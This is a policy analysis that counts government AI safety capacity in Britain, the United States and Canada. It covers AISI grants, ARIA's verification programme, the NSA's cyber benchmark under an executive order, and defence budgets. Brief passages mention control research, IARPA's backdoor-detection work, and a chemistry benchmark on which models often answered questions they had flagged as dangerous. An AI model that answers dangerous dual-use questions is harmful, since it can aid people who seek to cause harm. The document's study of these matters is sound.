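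The UK government announced the Challenge Fund as a £5 million programme. AISI wants it to support research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This directly tests additionality, though applicants have an obvious reason to claim they pass. AISI also keeps some control. According to its *Grants*, an AISI researcher helps each shortlisted applicant refine the proposal, and the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on agreed milestones.

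The Alignment Project is the largest of the three programmes and the hardest to account for. It funds research on how to make AI systems act as people intend and stay under human control. AISI launched it with just over £15 million, and new partners added £12 million in February 2026. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The backers include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, the British public funders UKRI and ARIA, Microsoft, Anthropic and several charities.

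AISI does not say how much of the £27 million it contributed. OpenAI gave £5.6 million and Canada gave C$1 million (roughly £0.5 million), so at least 23 per cent came from outside and AISI's own share can't be more than about £21 million. Amazon also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the £27 million includes all of those credits, the outside share is at least 41 per cent. If grantees spent the £6.1 million from OpenAI and Canada over two years, it would add about £3 million a year to AISI's resources, or 5 per cent of the institute's planned budget.

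OpenAI's money probably led to extra research. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant let AISI fund more of the projects that reviewers had already approved, without creating a new selection process or influencing the existing one. Some of those projects might have found money elsewhere, but there were few other funders. Transformer calculated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field and Transformer's own main funder, gave only about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

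With this gift, OpenAI, whose models AISI tests, now supplies a fifth of the money in AISI's largest research fund. OpenAI has no say over which projects get funding, and a charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer its grant. But AISI may want OpenAI to give again, which is another reason for it to stay on good terms with the company.

The £27 million is also not a yearly sum. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February, the UK government promised a second round of grants that summer. AISI later said on its web page *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

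Much of the research takes place abroad. The 60 projects are in eight countries, and the grantees include economists at Yale and MIT and physicists at Stanford. AISI can use what they learn, but a count of safety researchers in Britain should exclude them.

### Research councils and ARIA

UKRI spends far more on AI than AISI does. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* says UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, more than to any other area. UKRI's budget for AI research will rise from £143 million in 2026–27 to £397 million in 2029–30, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas*.

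Neither figure has a published safety share. If 1 per cent of the research budget went to safety, that would be £1.4 million in 2026–27 and £4 million in 2029–30. At 5 per cent, it would be £7 million and then £20 million, a third of the £60 million that DSIT planned for AISI in 2029–30. UKRI's safety spending could therefore add more to the British total than free supercomputer time does, but calculating it would require going through the grants one by one. Some of the £1.6 billion also pays for work that UKRI carries out for DSIT, so the same money could be counted under both bodies.

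The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, is easier to trace. DSIT funded it separately from AISI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme of that name, which began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027. In its annual accounts for 2025–26, ARIA reports spending £14.6 million on Mathematics for Safe AI, the research area that contains the programme, up from £2.3 million the year before. The £14.6 million is equivalent to 22 per cent of AISI's budget for the same year. Adding the whole £59 million to that year's AISI budget would overstate ARIA's contribution fourfold.

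The programme develops tools for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what its specification requires. ARIA originally wanted to use such proofs as a "gatekeeper" for powerful AI. An AI system would propose a plan for balancing an electricity grid, for example, and a separate checker would let the plan go ahead only if it came with a valid proof of safety. ARIA hoped this would help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

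ARIA has since refocused the programme on cybersecurity. Ammann, the programme's director, explained in the revised thesis of May 2026 that AI was improving faster than ARIA had expected and that early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building verification tools, and dropped a planned funding call for uses such as energy and supply chains. Its latest call, open until 1 July 2026, sought teams to build and verify security-critical software and other teams to attack it.

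This work still reduces a risk from AI, because software with fewer flaws is harder for an AI agent to break into. But it does little to help AISI judge how dangerous a new model is. AISI can't direct the work either, because ARIA chooses the projects and can end any of its research agreements with 60 days' notice. They signed a collaboration agreement in July 2025, which may give AISI early use of the results. ARIA's £14.6 million belongs in a total for British safety research, but only a small part of it, if any, should count as AISI's own capacity.

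### Guests, grants and a chemistry test in the United States

NIST lets outside scientists work in its laboratories as guest researchers. They usually stay on their home employer's payroll, so NIST gains labour that its budget does not show. The number of guest researchers at CAISI is not public.

NIST also offers research associateships through the National Academies, with applications opening in February and August. NIST itself pays for the associates, who are mostly recent PhDs, so their cost is already in its budget, though perhaps not in CAISI's part of it. NIST says that CAISI's Applied Systems team, which takes the associates, studies how AI performs in real workplaces and whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. An associate there might improve the methods behind a hacking test but would probably not run one.

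The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds safety research at universities. In 2023 it awarded $10.9 million under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme it ran with the charitable funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Learning-enabled systems include self-driving cars and robots as well as language models, so only some of the projects bear on frontier AI. In the same year NSF and NIST together gave $20 million to an institute for trustworthy AI in law and society, led by the University of Maryland. NIST's share is already in its own accounts, so adding the full $20 million to them would count that share twice.

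Companies also contribute directly. Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI developers, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem in October 2026. It was the first product of Scale's February 2025 research agreement with the US institute. Under such agreements, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a joint project but cannot give the company money. The institute's budget therefore does not include Scale's spending on DualChem.

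DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the models usually answered even when they had identified that a question could be dangerous. They were also no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

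If each question took five to ten hours of expert time at $150 an hour, replacing Scale's work on the questions alone would have cost CAISSI $450,000 to $900,000, or 4.5 to 9 per cent of its yearly appropriation. The questions are more useful to testers because Scale has kept them private, so developers cannot train their models on the answers.

The government chose chemistry, which suggests that Scale would not have built this test on its own. However, Scale sells testing services to governments and can use DualChem to advertise them. It also has ties to Meta, which bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025 and whose models CAISSI tests. CAISSI therefore needs enough chemists of its own to check that the questions are sound and the scoring is fair. The project also took 20 months to produce one benchmark, though Scale told FedScoop that it could easily repeat the process in other fields.

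### Institutes built as networks

Some governments have created a safety institute mostly by linking existing bodies. In January 2025 France announced a national institute for AI evaluation and security, known as INESIA, without setting up a new legal body. It brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government team that analyses digital platforms. India announced its institute the same month, with a "hub and spoke" model in which universities and other partners do much of the research.

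Canada's institute is also a network, but the government gave it new money. According to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024), a ministry leads the institute and the National Research Council studies government priorities such as cybersecurity. CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, funds university work. The government had set aside C$50 million for AI safety and gave CIFAR C$27 million of it. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database dates CIFAR's agreement from November 2024 to March 2029, so CIFAR's share is about C$6 million a year.

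Canada's figure covers different things from AISI's. More than half of Canada's C$50 million goes to outside research, while AISI's budget pays for a large technical staff of its own. The C$50 million already includes CIFAR's C$27 million, so adding the two would count CIFAR's money twice.

One Canadian contribution is especially easy to count several times. In July 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) announced that its institute would give C$1 million to AISI's Alignment Project through CIFAR. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects had been awarded what appears to be the same million. Each will get C$165,000 for a first year and perhaps a second. CIFAR presents these projects as part of both its own programme and the British one, so the C$1 million could appear in Canada's C$50 million, CIFAR's C$27 million and AISI's £27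 million.

A network without new money can still add capacity if its members stop duplicating each other's work. Suppose a network has four member agencies, and two of them are each about to spend six person-months building the same cyber test. If they learn of the overlap through the network and only one builds the test, they save six person-months. But if each of the four agencies assigns one person to network business for a day a week, that takes 9.6 person-months a year and leaves the members with less time for testing than before. At one day a fortnight, it would take 4.8 person-months, for a net saving of 1.2.

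A network could also let a university team use a security agency's secure computers, or give foreign institutes a single office to call. Companies may find it easier to sign one access agreement than four. Joint tests, shared access and staff with time set aside for the network would be evidence of added capacity. A list of members alone would not be, because it only counts staff the members already had.

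### Which research helps to test a model

Universities use the term "trustworthy AI" for a wide range of work, including fair lending software, reliable medical scanners and self-driving cars. Some of this work can help a safety institute test frontier models. The table sorts several projects by how much they would help with that testing.

| Project | Use in testing a frontier model |
|---|---|
| DualChem | Direct: testers can run it on a new model |
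| Statistics of rare failures (University of Alberta) | Direct: helps testers decide how far to trust a clean result |
| Economic theory of AI control (Yale and MIT) | Indirect: may suggest new safeguards, which testers could then check |
| ARIA's verification tools | Small: they mainly protect other software |
| CIFAR's network on faked evidence in court | Very small, though it may help judges a great deal |

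The Alberta project, one of the four that Canada funded through the Alignment Project, addresses a problem that every testing team has, which is that confirming a very low failure rate takes a very large number of tests. If a model fails with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, which requires about 3/p tries without a failure. For a failure rate of one in a million, that means about three million tries. Bei Jiang, who leads the project, plans to adapt statistical methods designed for rare events, which might let testers estimate such a rate with far fewer tries.

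Funders decide what counts as safety research, and their definitions differ. In *Our priority research areas*, AISI set the scope of the Alignment Project with two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. CIFAR's programme began with known and emerging risks and left the possible threat to human survival for later, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025). A Canadian project on deepfakes in court and a British project on deceptive models can therefore both count as "AI safety research", and a comparison of national totals would treat them as equal.

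An institute's testers are a better guide than grant titles to which outside research helps them. An analyst could ask them which outside methods they used in the past year, or look for those methods in published evaluations. Either approach would favour work that is useful now. Theory that changes how people test models in five years' time would score zero, so it belongs in a separate count of long-term research.

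### Training future staff

The best argument for counting research more broadly is that it trains people whom institutes later hire. AISI could not find enough AI specialists elsewhere in government, and its technical staff include people from the University of Oxford as well as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A student who learns to measure errors in medical scanners can use much the same statistics on a language model. AISI also gives away its testing software, including a program called Inspect, and Beaumont reported that academics around the world use it. Some recruits may therefore already know the institute's tools.

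Training people this way costs the safety budget little. In 2025 CIFAR awarded ten grants of C$100,000, each supporting up to two postdoctoral researchers for a year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). That is as little as C$50,000 (about US$36,000) per researcher per year. The Institute for Progress puts the yearly cost of a specialist at CAISSI at about ten times as much, though universities probably pay some of the postdocs' costs.

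Most people who train in AI never work for a safety institute. If a government funds 100 doctorates in machine learning at £100,000 each and three of the graduates join AISI, counting the full £10 million as safety spending would greatly overstate the total. Even the £300,000 spent on those three was probably not extra spending, because the government would have funded their doctorates whether or not AISI existed.

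Spending on broad research is therefore better treated as a condition for building capacity than as an addition to an institute's budget. It takes effect slowly. A student who starts a four-year doctorate in autumn 2029, when UKRI's AI research budget is due to reach £397 million, will not finish until 2033. The institute also needs vacancies when these students graduate. While CAISSI's hiring pause lasts, the centre has few ways to employ people trained at American universities.

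## Testing and assurance paid for by defence and intelligence agencies

Defence and intelligence agencies already have secure buildings and employ the kinds of hackers, weapons scientists and test engineers that a safety institute needs. In 2026 the US government gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the leading role in judging how good new AI models are at hacking. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. Its budget is secret, so anyone trying to count its AI testing has to work from presidential orders, senators' letters and the published budgets of other agencies.

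### Four activities that look alike in a budget

Military budgets use words such as "testing", "evaluation" and "assurance" for several activities, and only some of these help to find, measure or reduce risks from AI.

Of the work these agencies fund, testing commercial models for dangerous abilities is the closest to what a safety institute does. If NSA specialists check whether a new model can break into a well-defended network, they are measuring a risk from AI, so the work passes the purpose test. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic on similar tests of models' nuclear knowledge.

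Agencies also check that their own AI works reliably. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs a programme called COBRRA, which monitors models in active use, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Its tasks include spotting data drift, when the data a model receives in the field no longer resemble the data it was trained on. For example, a model trained to recognise vehicles in a desert may do badly in snow. This work also passes the purpose test, but like the army's test of its navigation software, it belongs in the separate count of assurance for the government's own systems.

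Research on robust or verifiable AI is harder to categorise. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran a programme called TrojAI to detect hidden backdoors in trained models. Safety institutes also look for these backdoors, so the research passes the purpose test. But it adds to an institute's own capacity only if the institute sees the results, and classified methods are available only to people with clearance.

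Buying AI for an agency's own use normally doesn't count as safety capacity. When an agency pays for a model to translate intercepted messages, it gains an ability, but nobody learns from the purchase whether the model is dangerous.

Using a model and testing it can be the same work. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA is trying out versions of Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking abilities. The agency uses it to probe the defences of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Such a session could be a test of a dangerous ability or practice for espionage. One way to distinguish them is to count the session as safety work if its results help Anthropic or network defenders prepare for what the model can do, but not if they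 go only to the people who choose targets.

The word "access" is equally ambiguous, so access alone is weak evidence of testing. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One points out that this could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system or testing it for security.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

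In May 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which largely settled the matter in the NSA's favour. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has a part on frontier models with three steps.

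First, the agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) 60 days to do this. They have to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but NIST does not share the lead. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was very good at designing nerve agents but poor at hacking would score low on it.

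The agencies then set a threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models exceed it and are therefore "covered frontier models". The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. The Commerce Department is not on that list, although its centre tests frontier models. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn why its model qualified.

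Finally, a developer can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure who need time to repair their systems. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval. If those partners were due to get a model on 1 October and the public on 1 November, the government could start testing on 1 September, two months before the public release.

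Only part of the scheme is voluntary. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right about the order's text, but the NSA can hardly benchmark an unreleased model that its developer has not shown it, so labelling before release depends largely on companies sharing their models. Once a model is released, the NSA can test it like any other customer.

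An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it. David Sacks, the White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition, said the shorter period of 30 days would let companies take part without delaying their releases. OpenAI gave its private testers slightly longer, five weeks, for GPT-5.6. Thirty days is enough to measure hacking skill, but it leaves little time to retest a model after the company repairs its safeguards.

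The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of other possible gaps, since major developers might decline to take part or the agencies might define covered models too narrowly. In August the White House created a further gap by telling developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, Defense One reported. Early testing is arguably most valuable for these models, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

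### Assurance in the national security memorandum

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on the AI that defence and intelligence agencies use themselves. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists four aims: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adoption means getting the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay", while assurance means that those models must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

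Some of this overlaps with AISI's research. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action, which is close to what AISI's control researchers study. But its assurance passage also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. This protects the military from its suppliers, but it could increase the risk from a faulty model if the maker had no quick way to switch it off.

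The memorandum set several deadlines that could produce real safety capacity:

- By 3 September, officials were to plan how to give national security agencies enough advanced computing, including an "AI test range".
- By 3 October, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI.
- By the same date, agencies were to form partnerships with willing companies, which could include joint exercises in attacking AI systems.

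The testing methods could be the most useful to CAISSI, because it could apply them to models that the NSA never examines. But the memorandum provides for publication only "where appropriate" and does not require the NSA to give CAISSI a copy. It also tells agencies to prioritise research on reliability and control, subject to available funds.

Congress had already asked for something similar. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set risk-based testing standards for publicly available models that the agencies run on classified systems, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* in ETO AGORA, Georgetown University's database of AI laws. The tests are for the government's own use, though some might also reveal faults that matter to everyone else.

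Critics doubt that the memorandum's cautious passages will have much effect. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to privacy and constitutional rights. The memorandum should count towards government AI safety capacity only if agencies put staff and money into the assurance work as well as the purchases.

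### New work without a new budget line

The Congressional Research Service found that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations. Congress had provided no separate money for the benchmark, and the order was unclear about what resources the agencies would need and which of them should do the technical work. The same problem affects the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, a joint office the order created to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse but had not specifically requested funding for it in its 2027 budget request.

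An agency that gets new duties but no new money has to move staff from other work. Suppose the NSA put 30 specialists on the benchmark. At the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 a year each, they would cost $10.5 million a year, slightly more than CAISI's whole appropriation, and no published budget would show it. Government spending would not rise, but the agency would lose the work those 30 people had been doing.

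As with lent staff, whether that work is additional depends on what the people doing it did before. If they were already testing AI hacking tools for the NSA's own use, the order may have done little more than rename their work.

Funding could come later. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists advancing the order among the bill's aims, but that entry gives no amount. Any money for the NSA could also be in a classified budget, so a future increase might be as hard to see as the present reallocation.

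In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through AISI, the British safety institute. AISI can therefore give intelligence agencies access to a company's model, and its budget covers at least some of the work involved. In the United States, the NSA deals with companies directly, at its own expense. Comparing AISI's budget with CAISI's therefore exaggerates Britain's lead in government testing as a whole, by an amount that nobody outside government can calculate.

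The NSA's access is not guaranteed either. Defense One reports that parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during an export control dispute between Anthropic and the administration. The NSA had done nothing to cause this. Its testers, like AISI's, can lose access to a model because of a decision in another part of the US government.

### What became public between August and November

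The agencies met their deadline, at least formally. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the White House had finished the voluntary framework but would not say what was in it, who had read it or when companies would start using it.

Later that month Kosiba said the NSA was having many conversations with frontier model developers. He did not name the companies or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. This suggests that some testing was under way by then, but does not show which agency was doing it.

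Protect Democracy, a non-profit, tried to find out more through a freedom of information request and then a lawsuit, as Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon returned 132 pages. The AI researcher Gary Marcus saw them and judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". His *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reproduced the first page. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in early November the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

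The public record up to December 2026 shows that the NSA has the authority to run the programme and that a framework exists, but not how many models the agency has tested, how many specialists do the work or whether any developer has changed a model as a result. An analyst can list the NSA as a source of safety capacity, with the amount marked unknown.

### CAISSI stops publishing

As the NSA's role grew, the civilian centre became much less visible. On 10 June, eight days after the executive order, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI, as the centre was then called, to stop publishing assessments of what leading models can do.

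One of the first objections came from Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican senator who supports the NSA's new role. In a letter of 26 June, he asked two White House officials to let the centre keep publishing "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He called the NSA's expertise critical and wanted the agency and the centre to work together. He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests and help businesses avoid unsafe products, and he pointed to the centre's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

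In August, members of Congress began asking about the halt, according to ABC News. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre answered informally to a White House office, which raised further doubts about its independence. The centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department, so its budget has not changed.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that the president's attention could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The account of the reporting line comes from two anonymous sources, and neither they nor the critics gave an example of the White House changing a finding. The halt to publication is better documented and has already had effects.

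The timing also suggests that AI policy is moving more broadly into the White House. In October, CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that Trump had formed a new presidential body after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies. It is not publicly known whether CAISSI's staff report to that body or to another office.

The halt reduces the government's own capacity only slightly, because officials can still read CAISSI's results. It mainly harms people outside government. A hospital choosing between two open-weight models can no longer look up a new government assessment of their security flaws, and a university team cannot check or reuse the centre's methods. The halt also casts doubt on part of the 2027 budget request, in which NIST promised to publish eight reports on frontier models in return for more money.

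### Secrecy and its costs

There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret. Some tests may rely on unrepaired software flaws, and publishing them would reveal those flaws to criminals. Hickok (2026) accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classification also stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Developers could train their models on published questions, and the higher scores would then be weak evidence of real ability. A public ranking of models by hacking skill would also help attackers choose one, especially if it included models that anyone can download.

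Hickok, who leads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects to how much else is secret under the order. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give Congress's auditors a role. Small companies and academics cannot find out where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently. By contrast, when governments assess drugs or cars, they publish at least some of their criteria and keep records that courts and independent experts can later examine.

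Mingyan Liu points out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. If, for example, most of the benchmark's tasks involved attacks on office networks, a model that was mediocre at those but excellent at breaking into cloud services might stay below the threshold, and the government would have no early access to it.

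Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and Defense Department contracts, and they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. The extra review would take time, but it would add another kind of testing capacity that defence contracts pay for and CAISI's budget does not show.

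Security concerns justify hiding test questions, unfixed flaws and perhaps detailed scores. They are a much weaker reason to hide how many models the government has tested, how many people it employs to test them or how a company can dispute a decision. The GPT-5.6 system card shows that partial disclosure can work, since it reports AISI's main findings without giving attackers working instructions.

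Secrecy about the size of this work also makes it harder for Congress to set budgets. A legislator deciding whether CAISSI needs $10 million or $100 million would want to know how much of the job the NSA already does. A smaller civilian centre might be enough for cyber risks if the NSA has 100 people testing models, but would leave a large gap if the NSA has only five.

### What the published budgets show

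Published defence budgets are detailed, but they do not list AI assurance separately. For example, *Breaking Down the DOD's Chief Digital & AI Office Budget for FY25* (Martin, 2025) puts the 2025 budget of the Pentagon's AI office at $139.9 million, including testing and guidance on assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. But HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*, an entry in a commercial database of government spending, shows a request of $371.8 million for a single line of the office's development work that year. The smaller figure therefore probably covers only part of the office, and neither source gives a separate sum for assurance.

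The office's main job is to get AI into use. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), who heads the office, told a House subcommittee in May how it was equipping the military's most demanding units. Its budget figures for adoption are easier to find than those for assurance. HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities* records a 2026 request of $582.6 million for a programme to speed up the use of AI and autonomous systems.

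The Department of War, as the Defense Department now also calls itself, had $336.1 million in 2026 for operational testing, which means trials under realistic conditions. For 2027 it asked for only $112.4 million, a cut of two-thirds. The account covers every kind of weapon and system, so most of it probably has nothing to do with AI. Even so, the proposed cut is a reason not to assume that AI programmes can draw on the Pentagon's general testing staff.

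DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has funded work on AI that resists deception. HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences* places AI within a wider DARPA project on mathematics and computing that also covers quantum science and the modelling of complex systems. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) devotes a volume to DARPA, so information on its spending is public. But getting a safety figure would require sorting its programmes by purpose, as with British research grants.

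Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) brings together GCHQ, the defence ministry's science laboratory, universities and AISI. LASR (2024) announced £8.2 million for the laboratory from the Integrated Security Fund, a government fund for national security work. Defence Online described this as an initial round, with industry invited to invest more. The sum would equal 12 per cent of AISI's £66 million budget for 2025–26 if the laboratory spent it all in one year, or about 4 per cent a year if it spread the spending over three years.

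Even this small sum needs to be divided, because the laboratory's mission is to reduce risks "to and from AI", according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*. Studying how criminals could use a model to attack a bank addresses a risk from AI, and is clearly safety work by the definition used here. Protecting the bank's fraud detector from hackers addresses a risk to AI, and may also be safety work if a hacked system could harm people.

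In the table, "unknown" means that no separate figure for AI testing or assurance has been established. It does not mean that the body spends nothing, or that the figure is secret.

| Body or programme | Year | Sum | Purpose | AI safety part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA: classified benchmark | 2026 | Unknown; existing funds | Testing models' cyber abilities | All of it |
| CDAO: work covered by ExecutiveGov | 2025 | $139.9M | AI tools, testing and assurance | Unknown |
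| CDAO: development line | 2025 request | $371.8M | Data, AI and digital tools | Unknown |
| Alpha-1 | 2026 request | $582.6M | Faster adoption of AI | Probably small |
| Pentagon operational testing | 2026 | $336.1M | Trials of all military systems | Unknown |
| Pentagon operational testing | 2027 request | $112.4M | Trials of all military systems | Unknown |
| DARPA: AI assurance research | – | Unknown | Robust and verifiable AI | Unknown |
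| IARPA: AI security research | – | Unknown | Hidden faults in models | Unknown |
| NNSA: AI testing | – | Unknown | Nuclear risks from models | Unknown |
| UK Laboratory for AI Security Research | From 2024 | £8.2M at first | Risks to and from AI | Most, if both kinds count |
| UK defence ministry: AI assurance | – | Unknown | Reliability of military AI | Unknown |

Adding up the sums in this table would give a misleading total. The two CDAO figures may overlap, some sums are requests that Congress may have changed, and the largest sums pay mostly for work that has little to do with safety. Figures from different departments can also overlap. For example, NIST helped run the tests for IARPA's TrojAI programme, so if IARPA paid for that help, both agencies' totals could include the same money.

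### The $9 billion for computing

The $9 billion requested in May 2026 for the intelligence agencies' AI computing is far larger than any figure in the table. A generous estimate of government safety spending could include it, on the argument that secure computers let the NSA test models on classified material. The full sum would be 900 times CAISI's yearly appropriation.

The argument is partly true. AISI cannot use Isambard-AI for secret material, for example. A secure machine could let specialists test a model against real military networks or weapons data. For such tests, a small amount of secure computing is more useful than a large amount of open computing.

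But testing would use only a tiny part of the $9 billion. A test of 500 hacking tasks with 20 attempts each needs about 5,000 GPU-hours, which cost $13,500 at $2.70 per GPU-hour. If the intelligence agencies ran 1,000 such tests a year, about 20 a week, the computing would cost $13.5 million. Spread over five years, the $9 billion comes to $1.8 billion a year, of which this very ambitious testing programme would use 0.75 per cent.

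Safety research that involves training models would need more computing. Even with ten times as much, safety's share of the money would be 7.5 per cent, and the rest would still pay for capability. Intelligence agencies have an obvious use for that capability because they collect far more speech, text and images than their analysts can review. Running models on that material all day, for thousands of staff, takes much more computing than checking a few dozen new models a year.

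The small share could still matter a great deal to a safety institute, since the $13.5 million in the example is more than CAISSI's entire budget for 2026. No published evidence supports counting any particular percentage of the $9 billion as safety spending. Crediting the government with even 1 per cent, or $90 million, would rest on the assumption that somebody must be using the machines for tests. An analyst who does count a share as safety also has to count the remainder as public spending on AI, on the other side of the comparison.

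The AI test range in NSPM-11 would be easier to count. If Congress funded the range, the government could state its cost, and the agencies could record how many hours they spent testing models for dangerous abilities and how many they spent checking their own systems. It would be better still to reserve secure computing for CAISI in writing, because the civilian centre would then control part of that computing.

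The Pentagon has made a similar request. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports that the 2027 budget request includes $4.2 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", in a programme that received nothing in the previous two years. All of it depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority. A Congressional Research Service report on the 2027 defence request lists AI among several priorities for which the Pentagon sought money this way. Like the intelligence agencies' $9 billion, the $4.2 billion should count as capability spending unless the Pentagon reserves part of the infrastructure for testing, and it should not count as available funding until Congress provides it.

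## Does counting the omitted capacity change the case for underinvestment?

The argument that governments underinvest in AI safety rests on three premises:

- Safety institutes have small budgets.
- The outside capacity that those budgets omit is too small, or too different in kind, to make up for this.
- A stated standard requires more than the institutes and their helpers have between them.

If all three premises are true, governments underinvest by the chosen standard. Anyone who cites only an institute's budget leaves out the premise about capacity outside the institute. Whether that premise holds depends on the standard, which may be the tasks an institute has to do, the ratio of safety spending to other AI spending, or the return on extra money.

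Few people dispute that the budgets are small, though some comparisons exaggerate the differences between them. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) compares the $30 million that CAISSI had received since its founding with $36 million for Canada's institute, $39 million for Singapore's and over $330 million for AISI. These are total commitments over different periods. If Canada's money has to last until its main research agreement ends in March 2029, it comes to about $8 million a year, less than CAISSI's $10 million.

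### What CAISSI's tasks would cost

In 2026 IFP worked out the resources CAISI would need to do everything the Trump administration had asked of it. IFP took the tasks from the White House's AI Action Plan and an announcement by the Commerce Secretary, sorted them into four groups and estimated the cost of each.

| Work of a fully equipped CAISSI | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5M |
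| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6M |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7M |
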